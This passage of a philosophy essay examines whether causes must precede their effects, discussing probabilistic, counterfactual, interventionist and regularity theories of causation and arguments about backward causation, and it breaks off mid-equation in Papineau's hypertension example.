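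Cartwright's solution is that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that is "otherwise causally homogeneous with respect to E". This means holding fixed all the other causes of E, except those that C brings about. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, comparing smokers and non-smokers with equal amounts of tar would make smoking seem harmless.

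This rule gives the right answer about heart disease, but we can apply it only if we already know the other causes of E. Cartwright accepted that the rule was not an analysis of causation. She thought two worlds could have all the same correlations and still differ in what causes what. She also thought the rule could distinguish causes from effects without mentioning time, because the factors to hold fixed are different in the two directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wayne Davis and Ellery Eells showed that the rule still sometimes counts effects as causes of their own causes, and Eells put the time condition back.

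Suppes doubted that anyone could know when a situation is causally homogeneous, since there is always a further way to divide the data. He discussed graduate admissions at Berkeley, where admissions across the whole university seemed to favour men. Most departments showed no such bias and even leaned very slightly towards women, but women had applied in large numbers to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppes treated such reversals as showing that a prima facie cause is spurious, and said he would ignore time order in discussing them. But time order matters here, because applicants choose a department long after their sex is settled. By Suppes's own definition, the choice therefore cannot make sex a spurious cause of admission, and it looks more like an intermediate step between the two.

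We could try to avoid Cartwright's circularity by holding fixed everything that happened before C, whether or not it was a cause of E. This requires only time order, and it resembles Good's use of the state of the universe. But no two smokers share their whole past, so nobody could collect the data. And if the past determines who smokes, no non-smoker could have the same past as a smoker, so there would be no comparison to make.

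### Pills that both cause and prevent thrombosis

In 1976 Hesslow described a case in which holding other causes fixed does not help. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein or artery. Pregnancy can also cause it, and the pills prevent pregnancy. Suppose that the two effects exactly cancel, as in these invented figures:

| | Thrombosis among women on the pill | Thrombosis among other women |
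|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant | 27 of 9,000 (0.3%) | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) |
| Pregnant | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 5,000 (0.6%) |
| Everyone | 35 of 10,000 (0.35%) | 35 of 10,000 (0.35%) |

The pill does not change the overall probability of thrombosis, so it is not a cause by Reichenbach's and Suppes's definitions. The table resembles the one for smoking and exercise, but under Cartwright's rule we cannot use the separate rows here, because the pill affects who becomes pregnant.

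This case violates faithfulness. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) points out that someone who trusted faithfulness and ignored time would conclude that the pill and thrombosis both influence pregnancy but not each other. Knowing that the thrombosis came after the pregnancy would prevent this mistake.

Exact cancelling would be a rare coincidence, and Papineau accepts that researchers may reasonably ignore it. But a definition of causation has to hold in every possible case, so one possible exception refutes it. This distinction seems right, although ignoring cancelling still carries some risk for researchers. Effects that nearly cancel are much more common, and in a small sample they look the same as no effect. Cancelling may also result from how a system works rather than from chance. If a gene produces a protein and also suppresses another gene that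 produces the same protein, the amount of protein may not depend on the first gene. Nancy Cartwright and Holly Andersen have argued that violations of faithfulness are widespread.

### Sea levels and bread prices

Other cases threaten the common cause principle because they involve correlations without causal links. Elliott Sober's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001) concerns two quantities that have both been rising for a long time. San Pedro's reply, also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, gives Sober's illustrative figures for eight years. The sea level in Venice rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread in Britain from 4 to 20. Each is below its average in the first four years and above it in the last four. The probability that both are above average in a given year is therefore 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if they were independent. Yet neither causes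 the other, and Sober thinks the two increases have separate causes.

Kevin Hoover replied that the figures show only an association in a sample. A real correlation would need a single probability distribution behind both series, and he denied that there is one. Daniel Steel accepted that the correlation is real and attributed it to mixing data from periods with different probabilities. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems with the existing defences and proposed a revised principle instead.

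A hidden common cause might also explain a correlation. San Pedro discusses a proof by Gábor Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that, for any finite set of correlations, we can add events to the description that meet all of Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the added events correspond to anything physical. If any event with the right probabilities counts as a common cause, Reichenbach's principle is safe from refutation only because it is so weak.

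Suppes's definition handles Sober's example better than the common cause principle does. *The Common Cause Principle* plausibly suggests that, given the sea level and the bread price at one time, their later values are independent. Nobody would call that earlier pair a common cause. But Suppes requires only that something earlier screens off the correlation, so this year's bread price correctly counts as a spurious cause of next year's sea level. Economists use a similar idea when they test whether one series helps to forecast another.

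### Entangled particles

Quantum physics provides a correlation that nothing earlier seems to screen off. Physicists can prepare two particles together, send them far apart and measure the spin of each along a direction of their choice. If they choose the same direction for both, one result is always up and the other down. They can make the measurements so close together in time that light could not travel from one to the other. The natural place to look for a common cause is the source of the particles.

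Suppose that some state of the source screened off one result from the other. The results never match when both particles are measured in the same direction, but if the state left either result to chance, the two would be independent given that state and would sometimes match. The state would therefore have to determine in advance the first particle's result for each direction, and the opposite result for the second particle.

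If the first particle has a fixed answer, up or down, for each of three directions 120 degrees apart, at least two of its answers must be the same. The physicists should then get opposite results at least a third of the time when they pick two different directions at random, one for each particle. Quantum theory predicts a quarter. John Bell proved the first result of this kind in 1964, and experiments by Alain Aspect and colleagues in the early 1980s agreed with quantum theory.

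Papineau notes that physicists and philosophers still disagree about how to describe this case causally. The case is a problem for Suppes's definition on any view, because the earlier measurement would count as a genuine cause of the later one's result. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two such distant events came first, so they would also have to disagree about which was the cause.

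### What time order adds to correlations

Pearl proved in 1988 that, under certain assumptions, time order and correlations together determine a unique causal graph. To construct it, we take each variable in order of time, find the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from all the other earlier ones, and draw an arrow to it from each member of that set. In the barometer case, pressure alone screens off the storm from the barometer, so the only arrow to the storm comes from pressure.

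Pearl's theorem assumes minimality instead of faithfulness, which is a stronger condition. Under minimality, the graph contains no arrow that we could remove without violating the Markov condition. This is enough to get the right answer in Hesslow's case. Pregnancy does not screen off thrombosis from the pill, since the pill triples the risk of thrombosis among women who are not pregnant. We therefore draw arrows to thrombosis from both the pill and pregnancy.

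The other assumptions are stronger. Every combination of values must have a nonzero probability, which excludes the dominoes. No common cause may be missing, and a missing one cannot be detected from the time order. If nobody had recorded the pressure, the same procedure would draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Finally, the theorem assumes that causes precede their effects, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

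Because these assumptions are about causes, the theorem does not define causation in terms of time and probability. A follower of Suppes could try to remove them by defining genuine causes as those that no earlier event screens off. But Suppes saw that, as long as no probability is zero or one, someone who has seen the data can invent an event that makes any prima facie cause spurious. He proposed to allow only events that we can describe with a given set of concepts, which makes genuine causation depend on the concepts we choose.

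Cartwright thought we need causal laws for a practical reason. Her insurance company, which served college teachers, once wrote to tell her that its customers lived longer than those of ordinary insurers, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Customers buy their policies before they reach old age, so the purchase comes before the long life and is correlated with it. Suppes could answer that an earlier factor, such as being a college teacher, screens off the policy from the long life. That may well be true, but Cartwright wanted to know what would happen to someone who bought the policy.

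## Counterfactuals and interventions

Cartwright's question about the insurance policy concerns a purchase she may never make. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, in other circumstances. In the *Enquiry*, Hume restated his first definition of a cause as a counterfactual, saying that if the first object had not existed, the second would never have existed.

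Hume's counterfactual clause can be false where constant conjunction holds, as when a sprinkler wets a lawn that rain would have wetted anyway. It can also be true where constant conjunction fails. Suppose a lamp has a loose switch that works about half the time, and someone presses it and the lamp lights. Pressing the switch does not always light the lamp, but the lamp would have stayed dark if nobody had pressed it. A regularity theorist may suspect that some hidden condition separates the successful presses from the others, but the counterfactual is true whether or not such a condition exists.

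### Lewis's counterfactual theory

In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis set out to defend Hume's clause as a separate theory. Earlier philosophers had seen little point in analysing causation by counterfactuals, because they understood counterfactuals no better than causes. Lewis explained counterfactuals using possible worlds, complete ways things could have been. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is more like the actual world than any world where A is true and C is not. To judge whether the lamp would have stayed dark if nobody had pressed the switch, we consider worlds where nobody pressed it that are otherwise as similar to ours as possible.

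The theory then takes three steps:

- **Causal dependence**: *e* depends causally on *c* if both events occurred, they are distinct, and *e* would not have occurred if *c* had not.
- **Causal chain**: a series of actual events forms a causal chain if each one depends causally on the one before it in the series.
- **Causation**: *c* causes *e* if a causal chain leads from *c* to *e*.

Lewis limited the theory to distinct events because not all counterfactual dependence is causal. If the law of gravitation had been different, the laws of planetary motion would have been too, but it does not cause them. He used chains of dependence because an effect may not depend directly on its cause when a backup cause would have produced it anyway. Cases of preemption still led him to revise the theory radically later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts.

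Lewis holds that a working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure but not the reverse, even though we can infer the pressure from the reading, given the laws and the state of the instrument. If the reading had been higher, he says, it would have been wrong. A barometer is smaller and more delicate than the weather, so a world with a faulty barometer is closer to ours than a world with different weather. Similarly, if the barometer had not fallen before the storm, the pressure would still have dropped and the storm would still have come.

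Lewis chose not to require that causes precede their effects, although this would have stopped causes from depending on their effects. He objected partly because the requirement would rule out simultaneous and backward causation in advance and make it trivial to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation. It would also fail to rule out a falling barometer as a cause of the storm that follows. He proposed instead that the closest world without an event usually matches ours until just before that event, when a small violation of the laws prevents it. This leaves open why we should match worlds by their pasts and not their futures.

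People do not always judge counterfactuals in this way. Lewis admitted that he was inclined to agree when someone explains an imagined higher barometer reading by a higher pressure. He thought it enough that one legitimate way of resolving the counterfactual's vagueness gives the right answer. But someone who does not yet know which event is the cause may not know which way to resolve it. An experimenter who moves the barometer's needle by hand has less of a problem, because it is clear what she changed and what she left alone.

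### Causes as means of control

Just before his two definitions in the *Enquiry*, Hume says that the only direct use of the sciences is to teach people how to "control and regulate future events" through their causes, but he leaves control out of both definitions. Agency theories include it by treating a cause as something an agent could use to bring about its effect. *Taking Control* (Strandin 2020) contrasts these theories with those like Hume's, in which people who believe in causes are passive observers of events.

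Agency theories offer a way to tell causes from effects without relying on which came first. In 1955 Douglas Gasking discussed iron that glows when it reaches a certain temperature. The heat and the glow seem to occur at the same time, but people make iron glow by heating it and have no general method of heating things by making them glow, so the heat is the cause.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1971 that one thing causes another if we could bring about the second by producing the first. He accepted that some causes would then come after their effects. A person who raises an arm thereby brings about the nerve events that happened just before the arm went up. A physiologist would say that the nerve events caused the arm to rise, so the example may be a reason to doubt the theory rather than to believe in backward causation.

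Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed the best-known version of the agency theory of causation in 1993. On their theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They stated this in terms of "agent probabilities". The agent probability of a storm, given that the barometer falls, is the probability that a storm would follow if someone freely chose to make the barometer fall. Since pushing the needle down does not make storms more likely, the barometer's fall does not cause them.

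Critics charged that the theory is circular because "bringing about" looks like another name for causing. Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. Someone can learn what it is for a thing to look red by seeing red samples, without first having the concept of red. They thought people similarly learn what it is to bring something about by doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Hume had argued that acting gives us no insight into any power, only experience of one event following another, but the comparison does not need such an insight. Price (2014) explains in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that "experience" in the comparison means practice, as when a school advertises for someone with teaching experience.

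This explains how people acquire the concept of causation. Price concedes that it does not explain what a world must contain for there to be causation, because agency is itself a kind of causation. He now prefers to use the theory to explain why creatures like us think in causal terms. That explanation is not circular, because an anthropologist can use causal words to describe people who do not yet have any. But used this way, the theory no longer explains what makes the pressure, and not the barometer, a cause of the storm.

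Critics complained that agency theories make causation depend on human beings. Nobody can move continental plates, yet friction between plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that, in its intrinsic and non-causal features, the earthquake resembles situations people can control, such as seismologists' models of moving plates. James Woodward objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale. To know that a model resembles the earthquake in the right way, we need to know that the same causes operate in both.

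Woodward also shows that a free act is not always a good test of causation. If an experimenter freely decides to push a barometer's needle down whenever she sees that the pressure has dropped, storms will still follow the needle's falls, even though the needle does not cause them. Similarly, if a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, they may recover afterward because they expect to, not because of the drug.

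### Woodward's conditions for an intervention

Woodward's own theory, which he set out in a 2003 book, replaces free acts with interventions. An intervention on one variable is a change imposed from outside that can affect a second variable only through the first. Let X be the variable we change, Y the possible effect, and I whatever changes X. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

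1. **I is the only cause of X.** While someone holds the needle down, the air pressure no longer has any influence on its position.
2. **I does not cause Y by a route that avoids X.** The doctor's act violates this condition, because being given any pill at all makes patients expect to recover.
3. **Nothing that affects Y by a route that avoids X causes I.** The experimenter who watches the pressure violates this condition, since the pressure causes both her act and the storm.
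4. **I leaves the other causes of Y as they were**, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y. The pressure must not change when someone pushes the needle.

Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention does not have to be a human act. A lightning strike that jams a barometer's needle could be one, and many deliberate human acts don't meet the conditions.

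This definition concerns the total effect of X on Y, which is zero in Hesslow's case because the pill's two influences on thrombosis exactly cancel. Woodward therefore separately defines X as a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed. If an intervention prevented all women from becoming pregnant, giving them the pill would raise their risk of thrombosis from 0.1% to 0.3%, assuming the figures in Hesslow's case reflect only the influences he described.

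### Replacing one equation

Judea Pearl describes interventions using structural equations. A structural equation says how a variable's direct causes, together with a noise term for everything the model leaves out, fix its value. The barometer case needs three:

- pressure = noise₁
- barometer = f(pressure, noise₂)
- storm = g(pressure, noise₃)

Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, which someone could disrupt without disturbing the others. To work out what would happen if someone forced the needle down, Pearl removes the second equation, puts "barometer = falls" in its place, and leaves the other two alone. In the causal graph, this deletes the arrow from pressure to barometer. The pressure still drops on 20% of days, and storms still follow the pressure as before. Pearl writes "do" for a forced change, so the chance of a storm is

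P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20,

which is the same as on any other day. Seeing the barometer fall, by contrast, raises the chance of a storm to 0.57, because the fall is evidence that the pressure dropped. Forcing it down destroys that evidence. The same model gives these results for the other variables:

| What happens | What we ask about | Chance if we see it | Chance if we force it |
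|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | Storm | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Pressure drops | Storm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Storm occurs | Pressure drop | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Seeing and forcing agree in the second row because nothing in the model affects both the pressure and storms. In the last row, a storm is good evidence that the pressure dropped, but making a storm by some other means would not have lowered the pressure. The second and third rows together show that pressure is the cause and the storm the effect. To conclude this, we needed the right equations but did not need to know which came first.

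Observations alone may not determine those equations. Suppose that the amount of fertiliser X on a tomato plant affects its leaf growth Y, and that both affect the weight of its fruit Z:

- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

Here U and V are noise terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. A model with this equation in place of the second fits every observation of X, Y and Z equally well. But the two models make different predictions about what would happen if a gardener trimmed the leaves without changing the fertiliser. In the original model, each unit of leaf growth removed reduces the fruit by three units. In the rewritten model, trimming makes no difference, because Y does not appear in the equation for Z. On the interventionist theory, the correct model is the one that correctly predicts the effect of trimming.

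### Where time order still enters

Hume's definitions require the cause to come first, but Woodward's four conditions don't require any temporal order. If moving a barometer's needle today could change yesterday's weather, and the movement met all four conditions, it would be a cause of something earlier. The conditions also allow simultaneous causes. Woodward's theory drops Hume's contiguity requirement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Newtonian gravity would still count as causal if it had turned out to act across empty space with nothing in between.

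Researchers include time in their causal models when two variables may affect each other. For example, practising the piano more may increase a child's enjoyment of it, which may lead the child to practise more. A graph without loops cannot contain arrows in both directions between the same two variables, so modellers give the variables dates. Practice this week then affects enjoyment next week, which affects practice the week after.

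If a causal model has no loops, we can list its equations so that each variable's causes appear earlier in the list than the variable itself. This order need not be temporal. If all causes precede their effects, there can be no loops among dated events, but a graph can also have no loops when some causes and effects are simultaneous.

Temporal order also matters in interventions, because people act first and then look for a result. Menzies and Price built this order into their account of how we learn the concept of causation, which is by experiencing successions "in which the earlier event is an action of our own". Woodward's definition has no such clause, so in his theory the order is part of how experimenters find causes, not part of what causes are.

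Without time, the theory needs another way to distinguish causes from effects. Pearl's replacement procedure is not enough, because an equation can be solved in either direction, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credits to Christopher Hitchcock. We can set the moon's gravitational pull to a new value and calculate the tides, or set the tides and calculate the pull. Similarly, physicists could imagine a different present state of the universe and calculate what its earlier state would have been, but that would not make the present a cause of the past.

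Woodward answers that interventions have to be possible in some sense. Some possible interventions on the moon's pull would change the tides, but no possible intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull. He adds that the asymmetry is in a sense already built into his four conditions, which seems right, since they require the intervention I to cause X and not the reverse. So we can use an intervention to discover whether X causes Y only if we already know the direction of the link between I and X. In an ordinary experiment we know it partly because the experimenter decided to act before anything happened to X. Time order is then evidence that I causes X, and we rely on that link to establish whether X causes Y.

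### Is the theory circular?

To find out whether a drug causes recovery, we need to know that the doctor's act caused patients to take it and did not affect their recovery in any other way. "Intervention" is therefore a causal term, and Woodward accepts that his theory cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but he denies that this makes the theory useless. His four conditions for an intervention do not specify whether X causes Y, so we can settle that question using what we know about other causal links. If this were impossible, nobody could learn anything from experiments. Pearl's definition is more open to the objection, because it requires every other mechanism to stay intact, apparently including any mechanism that leads from X to Y.

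The interventionist theory also has non-trivial consequences. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, his failure is a cause of its death, because an intervention that made him water the plant would have saved it. The failure is not a cause under theories that require causes to transfer energy or momentum to their effects, since nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

Strandin argues that Woodward's theory is viciously circular as a definition, and that earlier agency theories become so too once revised to exclude spurious causes. He keeps part of Woodward's theory as an account of how interventions give us causal knowledge. This division is reasonable because a researcher can take some causal links for granted while testing others, but a definition has to cover all of them at once. In Woodward's theory, the truth of "I causes X" depends on an intervention on I, whose own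 causal link to I must be explained in the same way, and so on.

### Causes that nobody could change

The moon causes the tides, but people cannot move the moon. Even a natural process might not be able to change its pull without breaking Woodward's second condition. For instance, a passing body massive enough to shift the moon would also pull on the oceans directly. Woodward replies that an intervention need not be physically possible. We only need to be able to describe it coherently and work out what would follow from a well-supported theory, as we can with Newton's theory for a moon in a different orbit.

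We have no clear idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten, so it is unclear what "being a raven causes blackness" implies about interventions. Statisticians such as Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have argued that claims of this sort, including many about race and sex, are defective or lack a clear meaning. Woodward is sympathetic to replacing them with claims about things that could change, such as the genes that control a raven's pigment. This works well for ravens, but readers who think that being a raven obviously makes a bird black will count the need for a replacement against the interventionist theory.

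Suppes's definition makes the earlier of two measurements on entangled particles a cause of the later result. But physicists cannot use one measurement to control the result of the other, so a theory that requires possible interventions can deny that either causes the other. Nothing exists outside the universe to intervene on it, and Pearl concluded that if we include the whole universe in the model, "causality disappears". Alexander Reutlinger disagrees, since we can still imagine a different state of the universe and calculate what comes next.

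### Papineau's objections

In his 2025 article, Papineau objects to explaining causation through action. In his example, wealthier parents are more likely to choose an expensive school, and their wealth also helps their children's exam results in other ways. The choice is a deliberate action but not an intervention, so the correlation between schools and results overstates what the schools achieve. To know which actions are interventions, we must first know what causes what. In his view, talk of interventions is only a technical way of saying that we should measure the influence of X on Y by their correlation once we hold Y's other causes fixed.

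The example is convincing against agency theories, but Woodward already agrees that many actions are not interventions. The claim about correlations is also too strong if it means correlations we could observe in the world as it is. In the row of dominoes, the second always falls when the first does. If somebody intervened by holding the second domino up, the first would fall but the third would not, which would show that the second's fall is a cause of the third's. Papineau's theory can give this result, but only because he bases it on equations rather than correlations.

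Papineau also doubts that Woodward can fully handle influences that cancel. Michael Strevens has argued that Woodward's definitions always assume that certain interventions do not themselves have cancelling effects. In Hesslow's case, holding pregnancy fixed reveals the pill's other influence on thrombosis. But that influence might combine two further effects that cancel, in which case we would need to add more variables to find it. Papineau does not try to settle the dispute. Researchers face much the same difficulty with faithfulness.

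### Whether a Humean can accept interventions

A follower of Hume can readily use interventions as a method, since Hume's own rules recommend new experiments to separate the essential circumstances from the others. Like Hume's second definition, Price's recent version of the agency theory explains causal thinking by facts about people, though it appeals to an agent's practice rather than an observer's habits.

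A Humean will find it harder to accept the theory as an account of what causation is. If the world contains only events and their patterns, something in those patterns must make it true that the third domino would have stood if the second had. A Humean can appeal to laws, meaning the generalisations in the best system, and work out what they imply if the second domino stays upright. But the laws alone do not determine which facts to hold fixed, and Woodward's conditions specify those facts in causal terms. Woodward sees no need for a non-causal answer. He agrees that science can usually explain why a counterfactual is true, but thinks it is an open question whether anyone can describe the underlying laws without using further counterfactuals.

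Papineau offers the Humean a way to avoid causal terms. He starts with deterministic laws, written as equations with noise terms, and requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. Suppose that U and V are independent in the tomato example. The rewritten model then fails this test because its noise terms are U and 3U + V, which tend to rise together. The test therefore favours the original model without anyone having to intervene by trimming leaves. For Papineau, X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of equations that passes the test, and he calls this a return to a regularity theory.

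He admits that some systems of equations pass the test but get the direction of causation wrong, and he would exclude them with further conditions, such as requiring that the equations also fit into larger systems that pass. If those conditions can exclude the wrong systems without mentioning causes, a Humean could still hold that causation consists in regularities. However, the independence of the noise terms would distinguish cause from effect, and temporal priority would no longer be part of the definition.

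## What makes one event the cause, if not time

If independent noise terms can distinguish causes from effects, Hume did not need to define a cause as coming before its effect. Critics object that this requirement rules out backward causation, in which a cause comes after its effect, and any account of time's direction in terms of causation. Hume also did not explain why causes come first.

The complaint about time matters mainly to people who want a causal theory of time. Gijsbers (2019), in *On the Causal Nature of Time*, describes a simple one in which every event has a number, causes always have lower numbers than their effects, and time is nothing more than this numbering. Relativity makes such theories attractive because it identifies an event's absolute future with the places and times that a signal from the event could reach. Hume cannot accept such a theory, since he explains causation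 by time. Gijsbers concludes that neither concept is more basic than the other. That would be just as bad for Hume, because his definition is useful only to someone who can understand "before" without already understanding "cause".

### Dancing for past bravery

The complaint about backward causation is serious only if backward causation makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) dates the modern debate to 1954, when Michael Dummett defended the idea and Antony Flew called it contradictory. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Dummett imagined a tribe that sends its young men to hunt lions. They spend two days travelling, two days hunting and two days returning. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four.

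One objection to the chief's dancing is that the men have already been brave or not, so there is no point in dancing now. Dummett compares this to a fatalist's argument during an air raid that you will either be killed or not, so there is no point in taking shelter. The fatalist's argument is bad, since you may survive only because you took shelter. The chief can likewise reply that the men may have been brave only because he was going to dance. He does not claim to change the past, because a backward cause would only help to make the past what it was, just as a forward cause helps to make the future what it will be.

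A better challenge is to ask the chief to dance after messengers have told him that the men were cowards. If he dances, he has evidence that dancing does not ensure bravery. If he tries and his legs keep failing him, he has evidence that he cannot dance whenever he likes. Dummett concluded that the chief can't consistently believe all of the following:

- his dancing goes together with the men's bravery;
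- he can dance whenever he chooses;
- he can find out whether the men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

Most people assume that they could find out about any past event in this way, which is why trying to affect the past seems absurd. But the chief could give up that assumption without contradicting himself. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that the chief need not give it up, and that bringing about the past makes sense even if there is no limit on what the agent knows.

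### Houdini and the coin

Max Black argued in 1956 that backward causation is impossible. In his example, Houdini announces how a coin will land one minute before the toss, and he is always right. His announcements do not influence the coin, nothing earlier causes them, and they have no common cause with the tosses. The example seems to suggest that each toss causes the announcement before it.

Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, finds two arguments in Black's reply. The first is that we can refuse to toss the coin after Houdini has announced how it will land. The toss would then cause his announcement on some occasions and not on others, which Black thought absurd. The second is that we could wait for the announcement and then try to make the coin land the opposite way. If we succeed, Houdini is no longer always right. If we keep failing, his announcement must somehow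 be influencing the coin, which would be forward causation.

Garrett answers the argument from refusing to toss by pointing out that events of one type can have different causes on different occasions. One switch may normally keep a light on, while a second switch takes over whenever the first is off. Similarly, refusing to toss the coin might cause the announcement that the toss would otherwise have caused. This would be very strange, because the tosser's forgetfulness or a lightning strike would also have to cause the earlier announcement. But Black claimed that backward causation is impossible, so one consistent story is enough to refute him. The other argument fails because people who can defeat Houdini's predictions may never do so. Even if they sometimes do, the toss may still cause the announcement on other days.

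These replies succeed against Black's claim, but they give us no reason to think that the tosses cause the announcements. An experimenter who hears the announcement and then reverses the coin is not intervening in Woodward's sense, because the announcement affects what she does. We would need an experiment in which a random device places the coin, regardless of what Houdini says. If he is then right only half the time, the coin's position does not cause what he says. If he is still always right, and nothing he says can affect the device, an interventionist would have a good reason to accept backward causation.

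### Backward causation in quantum mechanics

Entangled particles are the most serious candidate for real backward causation. The proof that no state of the source can explain their correlations assumes that this state does not depend on which directions physicists later choose to measure. Huw Price, who helped develop the agency theory, has argued since the 1990s that we should take seriously the possibility that the state does depend on those choices.

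If the later choice influences the earlier state, the source needs to fix results only for the directions that the physicists will measure, and the proof no longer works. The influence would run back along one particle's path to the source and then forward along the other's, so nothing would have to travel faster than light. Dummett's chief could escape contradiction by giving up the belief that he can find out about the past independently. Similarly, a physicist who wanted to defeat the correlation would have to learn the hidden state before choosing a direction, but can learn about it only by making a measurement.

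The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised October 2025) treats backward causation as an open question. Peter Evans argues that nothing we know about the structure of reality excludes it, provided that the future is as real as the past and the basic laws are symmetric in time. Tim Maudlin objects that we would have to give up the picture of the past generating the future, and with it the features that make local theories mathematically manageable. Another worry is that the backward influence must never be detectable before the measurement, which looks like the exact cancelling that violates faithfulness. Experiments have not settled the question, because the main rival interpretations fit the same results. Hume's definition would rule out backward causation without any physics, which is a good reason to look for another difference between causes and effects.

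### Mackie's fixed events

Mackie proposed that if two events are causally connected and one was fixed while the other was not, the fixed one is the cause. An event is fixed at a given time if it has already happened, or if something sufficient for it has. In Mackie's example of a house fire, someone could still have moved the flammable material away when the short circuit occurred, so the short circuit was fixed while the fire was not.

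Houdini's announcement is fixed once he has spoken, but the toss is not fixed as long as someone can refuse to make it, so the toss cannot be the cause. On this account, backward causation is possible only if something fixes the later event before the earlier one is fixed. Causes usually come first because everything in the past is fixed, unlike much of the future.

However, if determinism is true, the state of the world long ago was sufficient for everything that has happened since. No event was ever fixed while another was not, so no event would count as a cause or an effect under Mackie's test. The account also assumes that the past is fixed and the future partly open, which is very close to the asymmetry we wanted to explain.

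### Forks that open towards the future

Reichenbach looked for the direction of causation in patterns of correlation. A common cause and its two effects form a fork, in which the cause raises the probability of both effects and screens them off from each other. Humphreys (1980), in *Probabilistic Causality and Multiple Causation*, explains that Reichenbach thought a common effect could also meet these conditions, but only if its two causes had a common cause as well. So if only one event meets these conditions for two correlated events, it is their common cause. These forks open towards the future, so causes precede their effects.

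Reichenbach argued that a correlation needs an explanation and that a common effect cannot explain why its causes are correlated. Humphreys objects that this argument already assumes that causes explain effects and not the reverse, so we cannot use it to determine which events are the causes.

In *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, Papineau (1978) appeals instead to observation, saying that holding a later event fixed never removes a correlation between two earlier ones. For example, smokers are more likely than other people to drink, and this is still true among people who later die of heart failure and among those who do not. If later events caused earlier ones, we would expect some later event to be a common cause of two earlier ones, and holding it fixed would remove their correlation. We never find this, so Papineau concludes from observation, not by definition, that effects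 never precede their causes.

A later event can sometimes screen off a correlation, though. Suppose that a weather station's log always records correctly, a day later, whether the pressure dropped. Among days with the same log entry, the barometer's fall doesn't help predict storms, even though the entry came after both. Papineau admits that statistics can't separate factors that always occur together, and real logs do contain errors. But if the laws are deterministic in both directions of time, the complete state of the world next week fixes whether the pressure dropped today, so some condition on that state, however complicated, will work as a perfect log. The fork asymmetry therefore holds only for events that people can describe fairly simply.

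### Lewis's traces

Lewis's counterfactual theory needed a reason for judging possible worlds by how well they match our past rather than our future. In 1979 he answered that events leave many traces. He thought that each trace, given the laws, is enough to determine that the event happened, but that an event rarely has many separate earlier conditions that each determine it.

For example, when Ann rings a doorbell, she leaves a fingerprint on the button, sound waves in the hall and memories in several people's heads. To imagine that she did not ring, we need only a small violation of the laws of nature, perhaps in a few of her brain cells, and everything before it can stay the same. To make the later history match ours too, we would need many more violations to fake every trace. The closest world without the ring therefore shares our past but not our future, so only later events depend on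 the ring.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this method excludes backward causation, because holding fixed everything before the later event also holds fixed the earlier event that it supposedly caused. This is a good objection to holding the past fixed as a strict rule, but Lewis meant the practice to depend on whether traces mostly come before or after the events they indicate. In a world where most traces came before, causation would usually run backwards.

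In *The Causal Structure of Reality*, a draft he first posted in 2021, Papineau credits Adam Elga with showing in 2000 that traces do not strictly determine the events that left them. If we slightly alter the motions of the molecules in the hall after Ann rings and use the laws to calculate backwards, we can get a past in which nobody rang and the fingerprint formed in some bizarre way. One small violation of the laws would then be enough to make the later history match ours. Barry Loewer repaired the theory in 2007 by treating traces as evidence that makes past events probable, given that the universe began in a very orderly state.

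Papineau replies that this does not explain why one event leaves so many separate traces. He thinks Lewis had the explanation backwards. The joint effects of a cause are correlated, while the separate causes of an effect usually are not. An event therefore has many later signs and few earlier ones because causation already has a direction.

### Weight, anxiety and hypertension

Papineau bases that direction on the idea, taken partly from Daniel Hausman's 1998 book *Causal Asymmetries*, that an effect's separate causes are independent of one another. Suppose that among British adults weight and anxiety are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If high blood pressure caused both, they would normally be correlated with each other. Assuming that no common cause is missing, we can conclude that weight and anxiety both cause high blood pressure, without knowing when anyone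 developed any of the three.

If every variable has some independent source of variation, this reasoning leads to a definition of causation that does not mention time. A causes B if and only if:

- A is correlated with B;
- everything correlated with A is also correlated with B;
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

Under these conditions, anxiety counts as a cause of hypertension, but not the reverse, because weight is correlated with hypertension but not with anxiety. But the definition wrongly excludes the contraceptive pills in Hesslow's example, which cause thrombosis without being correlated with it. Papineau therefore moved from correlations to the equations that produce them.

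Let W, A and H measure how far a person's weight, anxiety and blood pressure are above or below average. The equations are:

- W = N₁
- A = N₂
- H = aW + bA + N₃

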